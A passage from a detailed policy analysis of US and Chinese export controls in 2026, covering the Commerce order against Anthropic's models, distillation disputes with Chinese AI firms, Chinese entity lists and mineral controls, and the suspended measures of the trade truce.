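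Commerce could reply that a user can learn a lot about a model by asking it enough questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A determined engineer can work back from object code to something like the source code. Yet BIS expressly excludes object code from its definition of deemed exports, so it would be strange to treat an ordinary chat with Fable more strictly.

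Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled cyber tool might itself be an export. That theory could support a ban on particular answers, but not on all answers, since most are harmless. Lutnick's letter did not mention individual answers.

Section 744.22 caused another problem, because it covers military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, while the order also covered Canadians and Britons. Commerce could argue that a model might pass through friendly countries to hostile ones. That argument is much less persuasive for a Canadian's Fable account than for a copy of the weights, which a Canadian could forward to anybody.

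Harvard Law Review also considers whether Anthropic could rely on the exclusion for published software. That defence looks weak for Fable, because Anthropic had sold access to the model but never published it.

In a letter dated 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and public-notice steps that ECRA requires before the government identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government in Washington, arguing among other things that online access is not a release.

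The critics have the stronger reading of the regulations, and BIS's later practice supports it. If querying a remote computer were already an export, BIS would hardly have needed to attach its November 2026 limits on rented computing to the chips. The critics might still have lost in court, because the grounds for challenging BIS are narrow.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June he exempted more than 100 American companies and federal agencies from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Fable remained restricted and that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved users "at any time". He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide by the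 next day.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter, which *Redeploying Fable 5* reports blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless requests from programmers. The paper adds that researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is true of the old safeguards, the case for the original order seems even weaker.

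Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. The exact terms of the promises are secret, and customers got no protection against another sudden shutdown.

The order came ten days after Trump signed an executive order on AI that disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Under the executive order, developers would instead give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request. Developers have good reason to agree to such requests after seeing Anthropic lose its best products in an evening, so the arrangement is formally voluntary but hard to refuse. Conner says it is unclear which models the framework covers, who may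 see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Foreign companies that build products on American models are not allowed to read the rules, so they cannot plan for them.

### Distillation

Even a strict control on weights would not prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. The developer never receives the other model's weights, and each answer on its own is harmless and ordinary. Companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of service.

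In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, and it attributed about 3.4 million of those to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to the House committee on China. In April the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mostly based in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

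Outsiders can't fully check these claims because the American companies hold the evidence. A large number of queries is weak evidence by itself, since a developer may query a rival's model just to compare it with its own. Thousands of accounts under false identities are harder to explain innocently. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Distillation on that scale cannot replace a model's basic training, but good examples can be very valuable in the later stages, when developers teach a model to reason or write code.

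Chinese officials and companies reject the accusations. In response to Kratsios, China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies and said that China takes intellectual property seriously. DeepSeek was more specific in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on the R1 model. The company said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages it used might contain some. That is plausible for V3's basic training, because the internet is full of text written by chatbots, but DeepSeek's statement does not address Anthropic's later claims about fraudulent accounts.

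American AI companies have imposed their own restrictions. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China or other places it does not serve. This combines the ownership test of the Affiliates Rule with the headquarters test for chips, and it has stayed in force while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. Such bans stop a Chinese company's openly declared subsidiary in Singapore but are weaker against a reseller or a false name, which is how Anthropic says the three companies gained access.

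Some American officials have suggested that they were about to impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, and industry has campaigned against the idea, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed a bill to identify and punish foreign companies that extract key features of closed American models, possibly with sanctions.

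Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would be a poor remedy. A listing could hurt the company by cutting it off from American chips and servers, and the threat of one might deter others. But if a query is not an export, a listing would not clearly stop Moonshot from using Claude, which Anthropic already forbids. As with Zhipu, Americans could also keep downloading the company's published weights. To restrict those downloads, the government would need powers over foreign technology coming into the country, such as those in a 2019 executive order on information technology that Harvard Law Review describes as designed for imports. BIS's 2026 additions to the list, up to late November, concerned the diversion of chips and gave no sign that it would use the list this way.

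## How China and other governments list foreign companies

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) can use its export control list to cut a foreign company off from Chinese goods, much as the Entity List cuts a Chinese company off from American ones. It can use a separate list, the unreliable entity list, to ban a foreign company from selling to China or investing there, which the Entity List does not do.

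### China's export control list

The legal basis for the export control list is China's Export Control Law of 2020. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) adds detailed rules for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. MOFCOM may list a foreign buyer that has broken the rules on end users and end uses, that "may endanger national security and national interests", or that will use the goods for terrorism. It may also list a company on security grounds because another Chinese department has already restricted dealings with it. The regulation has no equivalent of the "specific and articulable facts" that American officials need to list a company, so MOFCOM has at least as much freedom as BIS.

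Chinese exporters may not sell dual-use items to a listed company unless MOFCOM approves the sale, which it can do only in special circumstances. This rule is stricter than a presumption of denial but covers fewer goods than most American entries. For example, a listed American drone maker can still buy Chinese office furniture.

MOFCOM also keeps a watchlist, similar to BIS's Unverified List, of buyers that fail to cooperate with its checks. An exporter needs a separate licence for each sale to a listed buyer and must submit a risk assessment. MOFCOM normally has 45 working days to decide an application, but that limit does not apply when the buyer is on the watchlist.

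In June 2026 MOFCOM put ten American companies on the export control list, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal Drones, Ball Aerospace and the military vehicle maker Oshkosh Defense, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). The Pentagon had announced new Section 1260H designations of Chinese companies that month, and Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) discusses the two lists together. After the European Union put 14 Chinese and Hong Kong entities on a sanctions list, MOFCOM openly reciprocated on 24 July by listing 14 European entities, including semiconductor companies and universities.

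These listings also bind suppliers outside China. According to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*, companies abroad may not pass Chinese-origin dual-use items to the 14 European entities and must stop any such business at once. A distributor in Penang therefore has to check its customers against Chinese lists as well as American ones.

The same regulation affects how well American controls work, because it bars people and companies in China from accepting a foreign government's export-control inspections without MOFCOM's consent. Violators face fines of up to 3 million yuan. A Chinese buyer may therefore have no legal way to let American officials count its chips, even if it wants to. BIS can still list the buyer if its government keeps blocking inspections.

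### The unreliable entity list

MOFCOM's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020) are based on China's foreign trade and national security laws. Under the provisions, China can list a foreign company for endangering Chinese sovereignty, security or development interests. It can also list one for cutting off or discriminating against a Chinese company, if this violates "normal market transaction principles" and causes serious damage.

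The second ground creates a problem for companies that follow American law. If a supplier stops selling to Huawei because BIS requires a licence, Chinese officials could treat that as discrimination. The supplier could reply that obeying the law is normal market behaviour, but Chinese officials decide whether to accept that argument. The risk is greater for a company that restricts sales more than American law requires.

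Officials can ban a listed company from trading with China or investing there, bar its staff from the country, cancel their work permits and impose fines. A Chinese company that needs to keep trading with a listed company can apply for permission. On paper, the procedure is fairer than BIS's because a company under investigation can defend itself before the decision. Officials may also give it time to change its conduct, and must remove it from the list if it makes the change and repairs the damage. But they can skip the investigation if they consider the facts clear.

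MOFCOM first used the list in 2023, against Lockheed Martin and a unit of Raytheon, over arms sales to Taiwan. In April 2025 it listed 11 companies, including the drone makers Skydio and BRINC, for a similar reason (MOFCOM, *The Spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce responded to a reporter's question*, 2025).

MOFCOM has also listed technology companies without large weapons businesses. In March 2025 it barred the American company Illumina from exporting gene-sequencing machines to China, and it lifted the ban that November after trade talks. In October 2025 it listed 14 more entities, including the drone maker AeroVironment, the cyber-intelligence firm Recorded Future and TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them. The stated reasons included helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Adds More Foreign Entities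 to Unreliable Entity List* (2025). TechInsights had found the Sophgo chip inside Huawei's AI processor. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce adopted order adding 14 foreign entities*, the ban on dealing with these 14 extends to sharing data. That restriction matters a good deal to a firm that sells research.

On 5 August 2026 China also tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States and put seven American companies on a list under its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a Japanese account, describes these measures as a response to American bans on foreign-made communications equipment and on imports from 43 more Chinese companies over forced labour in Xinjiang.

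Defence contractors sell little to China, so a trade ban loses them few sales. Losing Chinese parts can hurt them much more. Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone after earlier Chinese sanctions cut off its battery supplier in October 2024. The timing of most of these listings suggests that China uses them mainly to retaliate, but many of the companies do supply armed forces, so the security reasons have some basis.

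### Minerals and the phrase "in principle"

China also decides in advance how it will treat licence applications. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, MOFCOM issued *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024). The notice prohibits exports of dual-use items to American military users or for military uses. Under a second clause, exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States are "in principle" not permitted, and graphite is subject to stricter checks. Gallium is used in radar and power electronics, and germanium in optical fibre and infrared sensors.

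"In principle" lets officials make exceptions, so the second clause works like a presumption of denial. IEA's *Strengthening the Export Control of Relevant Dual-Use Items to the United States* (2025) describes it as a policy of generally refusing licences. MOFCOM did not say what would justify an exception. The notice also bars anyone in a third country from passing the Chinese materials to American buyers. China has suspended the second clause until 27 January 2027, but not the ban on military sales.

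The rare-earth rules of 9 October 2025 went further. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, among other things, and such magnets are found in chipmaking machines as well as missiles and electric cars. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) covers three kinds of goods on an attached list:

- rare-earth items that originate in China
- foreign-made items that contain Chinese rare earths
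- foreign-made items produced with Chinese rare-earth technology

DIGITIMES reports a threshold of 0.1 per cent of the product's value for foreign-made items containing Chinese rare earths. A $1,000 magnet assembly made in Germany would reach it with $1 of the listed Chinese materials. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) compares these provisions to the American rules on controlled content and foreign direct products. The usual American content threshold is 25 per cent.

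MOFCOM's review policy varies by buyer and use. In its translated notice, MOFCOM (2025) refuses applications "in principle" for foreign military users, for companies on the export control list or watchlist, and for subsidiaries in which such a company holds at least 50 per cent. The 50 per cent rule appeared ten days after BIS's Affiliates Rule took effect, and MOFCOM presented its new controls partly as a response to that rule. MOFCOM refers to a single parent's stake and, unlike BIS, does not mention adding up the stakes of several listed owners. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* notes that China's 50 per cent rule covers only the items in this notice, not all Chinese controls.

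MOFCOM reviews applications connected with advanced chips case by case. Squire Patton Boggs lists the uses: logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, the equipment and materials to make either, and research on AI with potential military uses. The logic threshold is close to BIS's "16/14 nanometer" line. MOFCOM could have used this review to slow supplies to the factories that make Nvidia's processors, or to ask their owners for information about customers.

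| China's policy | Applies to | Closest American policy |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Dual-use items for American military users | Policy of denial |
| "In principle" not permitted | Gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States; rare-earth items for foreign military users and listed companies | Presumption of denial |
| Case by case | Rare-earth items for advanced chips or AI with potential military uses | Case-by-case review |

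Only the prohibition is in force. The October 2025 rules' controls on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December, according to Geopolitechs, but China suspended the rules before then. Nobody therefore knows how MOFCOM would have traced such small amounts of material through foreign factories. It would probably have relied on suppliers' paperwork, much as BIS does.

### Controls on exporting Chinese AI

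China regulates technology exports through a catalogue with three categories. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence for restricted ones, and need only register contracts for everything else. On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power.

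China's draft export controls would ban exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code, the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exporters would need a licence for AI that helps people find software flaws. MOFCOM says most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

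For restricted models, the ministry set out in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of answers to reporters, how it would treat the main ways of offering a model abroad:

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, website, app or online software | Not covered |
| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | Not covered |
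| Installs the model in its own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| Releases the technology as open source | Automatic licence; not covered once public |

MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. DeepSeek could therefore answer a Jakarta bank's questions from servers in China without a licence, but would need one to install a restricted model on the bank's own machines. Critics of the June 2026 order against Anthropic preferred a similar reading of American law. If China adopts the draft, it will have a general licence requirement for some AI models, which the United States does not have.

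The registration requirement is separate from these proposed licences and took effect immediately. Under MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a company must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including those the draft would later prohibit. Exports that had begun but were unfinished on 16 October are covered as well. Registration is required when a company:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent
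- licenses technology in China for use abroad
- comes under foreign ownership or control, if it owns the technology
- receives a notice from MOFCOM telling it to register

The last of these gives MOFCOM a power similar to BIS's "is informed" letter. The company must identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its use and the expected value. It must decide for itself whether its technology is covered. The announcement does not require MOFCOM's approval or set a waiting period, so it creates a reporting duty rather than a licence requirement. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. The public comment period closed on 15 November.

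DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-media account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). This suggests that officials treat publishing a new model's weights as an export that must be registered, even though technology already in the public domain is exempt. Selling API access probably doesn't require registration, since it transfers no rights in the technology, but MOFCOM could require it by issuing a notice.

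The requirement lets Beijing see early which models are going abroad and to whom. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials had already discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.AI). The draft is milder, and largely leaves Chinese companies free to keep publishing capable models and selling cheap access, which have gained them foreign users.

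### Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands

Taiwan added Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025. Taiwanese companies now need a government permit to export strategic high-technology goods to these companies. American rules already stopped TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, so the listing matters most for Taiwanese goods outside the EAR, such as materials and tools made without controlled American technology. It also lets Taiwan act under its own law. Neither government had listed Sophgo when TSMC made its chips, so a list of names would not have blocked those orders.

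Japan's Foreign End User List names organisations the government suspects of involvement with weapons of mass destruction. A Japanese exporter needs a licence to sell them even ordinary industrial goods, unless it is clear that the goods will not be used for such weapons. The exporter can often make that judgement itself, whereas a supplier to a company on the Entity List has to apply for a licence however harmless the sale looks. Because the Japanese list is designed around weapons programmes, it is also poorly suited to restricting sales to a Chinese AI laboratory with no known connection to one.

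The Netherlands controls chipmaking machines by type and has no equivalent of the Entity List. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on chips, and it has never shipped one to China. Since September 2023 it has needed a Dutch licence to export its more advanced deep ultraviolet machines outside the European Union, and in 2024 the government extended the requirement to two older models. Officials decide applications case by case, and the requirement applies whether or not BIS has listed the buyer. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023.

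Dutch and Japanese controls match the American ones most closely for the most advanced machines, and less closely for older equipment and particular buyers. BIS largely exempted Dutch and Japanese toolmakers from its footnote 5 rule, so a Chinese factory on the Entity List may still be able to buy a machine that the Dutch and Japanese governments do not control. Maintenance rules also differ, because the American restrictions on supporting advanced Chinese chip factories apply to American engineers but not to Dutch or Japanese engineers.

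Washington wants to close these gaps. Coordination with allies on chipmaking equipment was a priority in BIS's report for 2025, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a Shenzhen trade bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心. The Match Act is meant to press allies to adopt American limits. Restricting older machines is worth the effort because SMIC used deep ultraviolet equipment to make the 7-nanometre processor in Huawei's 2023 flagship phone. But Dutch and Japanese companies would bear much of the cost in lost sales, and their governments also have to consider how China might retaliate.

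## How controls are paused and adjusted in trade negotiations

The Affiliates Rule and China's October 2025 rare-earth rules are both on hold under a trade truce that runs to 10 January 2027. The two governments announced these suspensions and gave them end dates. The United States has also softened its controls in less visible ways, for example by approving new listings and then not publishing them.

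### Ways to soften a control

The methods differ most in what happens if officials take no further action.

| Method | If officials do nothing more | How they can restore the control | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published stay with an end date | The control returns on the set date | It restores itself | Affiliates Rule |
| Listing approved but not published | The company stays off the list | Publish a rule, which can take effect the same day | DeepSeek |
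| Softer review policy | The policy stays soft | Publish another rule, or refuse applications anyway | H200 for China |
| Licence granted | Sales can continue until it expires, usually after four years | Suspend or revoke it | H20 and H200 |
| Rescission | The control is gone | Write and publish a new rule | AI Diffusion Rule |

In its November 2025 Federal Register notice staying the Affiliates Rule, BIS removed the rule's text from the EAR on 10 November 2025 and scheduled its return for 10 November 2026. The rule would have returned automatically, so BIS extended the stay to 10 January 2027. BIS has still not responded to the public's comments on the original rule, but says it will consider them in later rulemaking.

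BIS can keep a company off the list indefinitely by not publishing its listing. This is the easiest concession for Commerce to make, because several departments vote on a listing but Commerce publishes it. Removing a company is much harder, since every department has to agree. BIS did remove one Chinese entity on 10 November 2025, the day the stay began. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities* notes that BIS cited commitments to improve compliance, so the date may be a coincidence.

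A softer review policy, such as the one the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted for the H200 in January 2026, lasts until officials publish a new one. Without announcing anything, they can make the current policy stricter in practice by leaving applications undecided. The other government would find it hard to prove that the delay was deliberate.

Rescission is the hardest step to reverse. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and it could have reversed that decision at any time until it rescinded the rule in November 2026. BIS would now have to write a new rule to restore those controls.

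Reinstating a suspended export control is easier than recovering goods sold while it was suspended. By 10 January 2027, subsidiaries of listed companies will have had 14 months to buy American equipment that the Affiliates Rule would have restricted, and they can keep whatever they have bought.

### The exchange of restrictions in 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Five days later the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

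American and Chinese negotiators agreed in Geneva in May to cut tariffs for 90 days. American officials expected rare-earth shipments to recover too, and when the shipments didn't, they accused China of holding up licences. In late May BIS sent letters to the main makers of chip-design software, requiring licences for sales to China. It withdrew them in early July, after talks in London at which China agreed to speed up its rare-earth approvals.

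Less than two weeks later, the US government promised licences for the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters that this was part of the agreement on magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restriction a negotiating chip. A larger supply of magnets did not reduce the risk officials had cited in April, that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

The next round began on 29 September, when the Affiliates Rule took effect. China responded on 9 October with its new rare-earth rules. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes them as a dramatic expansion of the April controls. On 10 October Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff and controls on critical software, both from 1 November.

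Neither threat took effect. Negotiators worked out a truce in Kuala Lumpur at the end of October, and Trump and President Xi Jinping confirmed it in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

### The truce and its deadlines

Under the truce, each government suspended its own measures by its own notices, mostly for one year from 10 November 2025. The truce is not a treaty, and if one government breaks its commitments, the other cannot take it to a court or an arbitrator. It can only let its own suspensions lapse or impose new measures.

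When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China pledged to buy Boeing aircraft. Xi's visit to Washington in September led to a two-month extension, which China Briefing's *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (2026) calls "important but short-lived clarity for businesses". On 6 November Vice-Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator, held a video call with Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the two governments had formalised the extension by 9 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week and are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

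The table matches the suspensions by subject. Most of the dates come from *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026).

| The United States suspends | Until | China suspends | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | 10 January 2027 | October 2025 controls on rare earths, superhard materials and battery products | 10 January 2027 |
| 24 per cent additional tariff | 10 January 2027 | 24 per cent additional tariff | 10 January 2027 |
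| Measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding | 9 January 2027 | Port fees on US-linked ships, and a related investigation | 10 January 2027 |
| No direct counterpart | – | Restrictions on 16 American entities on its export control list and 11 on its unreliable entity list | 10 January 2027 |
| No direct counterpart | – | "In principle" refusal to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | 27 January 2027 |

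The first row matters most for export controls. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists six Chinese notices in that package: numbers 55 to 58, 61 and 62 of 2025.

The table's tariff row is less balanced than it looks, because American courts have ruled the emergency tariffs invalid. The US government plans to replace them using Section 301 of its trade law, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. China says it will adjust its own tariffs depending on what the United States does. The United States also extended 178 exclusions from its existing Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods, a concession not shown in the table.

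China's suspension for the 27 American entities is partial. Chinese exporters still have to apply before they sell dual-use items to 16 of them or do business with the other 11, and the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) promises to approve applications that meet its requirements. In US licensing terms, this is a presumption of approval. The applications also let Chinese officials see each proposed sale and delay it if relations worsen.

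The last row dates from December 2024, when China restricted these minerals in response to American controls on memory and chipmaking equipment. The United States has kept those controls, so China made this concession without resolving its original complaint. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025) first suspended the restriction until 27 November 2026, and *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports a two-month extension. The rare-earth licence requirements of April 2025 remain in force.

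Because the mineral suspension ends 17 days after the others, China could let the others lapse on 10 January and still have a further restriction in reserve. The extension is short, so companies have to prepare both for the suspensions to end and for them to continue. An American supplier can sell ordinary servers to a listed company's subsidiary in December without a licence, but a delivery in late January might need one.

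### DeepSeek and the unpublished listings

The largest group of measures the United States has reportedly held back does not appear in any notice. In June 2026, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that the End-User Review Committee had approved DeepSeek and CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips, for the Entity List in 2025. Two people familiar with the matter said that listings for more than 100 other companies were also awaiting publication, as the administration tried to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

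One source said that at least 75 Chinese entities working on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models had been through the committee. Several others were due for listing because they had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland in September 2025. Another source described dozens of companies that officials had identified as selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. Reuters does not say whether the committee had voted on those companies.

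The US government has not published a case against DeepSeek. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that the company had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get restricted chips. Evidence for either claim would easily meet the legal standard, which requires only a significant risk. Anthropic did not publicly accuse DeepSeek of distilling Claude until February 2026, after the reported vote, so that accusation is unlikely to have been the reason for it. CXMT was already on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but that list does not restrict exports.

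DeepSeek already needs a licence for advanced AI chips. A listing would extend that requirement to ordinary American servers and software, and make the company ineligible for the H200 licences open to unlisted Chinese buyers. CXMT has more to lose from a listing, because a memory factory needs a steady supply of machines, spare parts and maintenance, and American companies are among the main suppliers.

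Public records support part of the Reuters account. BIS had last added to the list on 8 October 2025, when it added 26 entities and three addresses, with 19 of these entries under China. Just over eight months later, Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at CSIS, told Reuters that this was the longest gap between additions in more than a decade. The gap eventually reached 411 days.

The gap shows that BIS had stopped listing companies, but not why. Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese parties since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions. Trump later gave a similar explanation for the delay over Megaspeed, defending Lutnick as simply being careful not to upset China (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). His account makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to slow paperwork.

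BIS did not explain the gap or comment on DeepSeek and CXMT. It said that it used "many policy and enforcement tools", including the Entity List, every day. That was true of the existing entries, but they do not restrict companies that have not been added. Luck compared the work to whack-a-mole and thought the pause was probably letting American technology reach adversaries.

Delayed designations may matter more for obscure companies than for famous ones. American suppliers have read about DeepSeek and can decide for themselves how cautious to be, but they may know nothing about a small distributor that sends parts to a drone factory. This point, made by one of Reuters' sources, is a good reason to doubt that delay is harmless just because the best-known companies are already under scrutiny.

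Beijing's response was restrained. Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, repeated China's opposition to the Entity List and urged the United States to stop politicising trade and technology. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) also quotes the Chinese academic Hu Qimu, who said the reported delay, if true, was "a positive signal" and argued that the controls had done little to slow China's progress.

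BIS had not listed DeepSeek or CXMT by early December 2026. Since the Reuters report, it had added only Megaspeed and the six other firms listed on 23 November, all of which Bot Mutiny names. Some of those seven could have been among the unnamed companies in the backlog, since Bessent said many departments had been pushing for the Megaspeed listing. But none of the seven is listed under China, so the Chinese companies that Reuters described are almost certainly still in the backlog.

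### New controls during the truce

BIS released its rule on rented computing the week before the Megaspeed listing. The truce survived both, partly because the suspensions the two governments had announced did not include a general freeze on new controls. The American suspensions covered the Affiliates Rule, tariffs and shipping.

Both governments had already taken measures outside the truce. BIS guidance in May confirmed that chip licences were still required for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In June the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmakers BYD and NIO to its list of Chinese military companies. In October the US government ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

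China protested each time. Its response to the chip guidance, in Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), contained no specific threat. Bloomberg Government's *China Rebukes US Over ‘Military’ Labeling of Its Top Firms* (2026) reported that China warned of "resolute and forceful" countermeasures after the Pentagon's designations. China put ten American companies on its own export control list the same month, so it too evidently thought new listings were compatible with the truce.

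American politics influenced the timing of the November measures more than diplomacy did. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of spying for China. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, proposed a bill that would have given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to list Megaspeed. Morrison Foerster also cites predictions of intense congressional oversight as part of the background to the rule on rented computing.

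Treasury Secretary Bessent had spoken to He Lifeng about the truce ten days before BIS filed that rule, which his department helped write. Treasury was also leading the talks with China, so it must have judged that the talks could withstand a new chip control.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the Megaspeed listing could stop the firms from buying AI chips, because BIS had left out the footnote on foreign-made products. BIS replied that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now illegal wherever they were made. BIS is probably right, because its foreign direct product rule for such chips already applies worldwide.

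China's first response to the rented-computing rule came on 17 November. MOFCOM said the rule departs from the consensus between the two presidents and promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The warning came days before the Shenzhen summit (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026).

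The day after the Megaspeed listing, China extended its suspension of the mineral restrictions. It could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire on 27 November. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under China's commerce ministry, said China was "having some patience" while the United States decided what it wanted, and that China still had many options. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American chip measure went further. Both spoke to The Straits Times, whose article *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) adds that Xi wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027.

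Huang's return may also have helped. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump intervened. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called this a "huge victory" for the Chinese, because Huang favours selling them chips. Zhao did not think China was rewarding Huang's return, and nobody has produced evidence of a connection.

A simpler reason for waiting is that the rule has barely begun to affect Chinese companies. Data centres that already rent them large amounts of computing power have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, more than five weeks after the main truce deadline. China loses little by waiting to see how strictly BIS treats the applications. Its restraint in November is therefore weak evidence about what it would do if BIS refused most of them.

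### Whether to bargain with security controls

Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that the gap in listings showed trade policy "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". On this view, officials should restrict a sale because it is dangerous, and a Chinese promise to buy aircraft or soybeans doesn't reduce the danger. Bargaining may also damage the remaining controls, because the Dutch and Japanese governments will be less willing to give up sales for the sake of security if they think Washington might trade away its own restrictions.

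The case for bargaining over export controls starts from America's dependence on China. The Straits Times puts China's share of the world's primary low-purity gallium at 99 per cent, and American carmakers and arms manufacturers need Chinese magnets. A government in that position needs something to offer, and it cannot offer to lift a permanent control. A permanent control also gives a foreign company no reason to change its behaviour.

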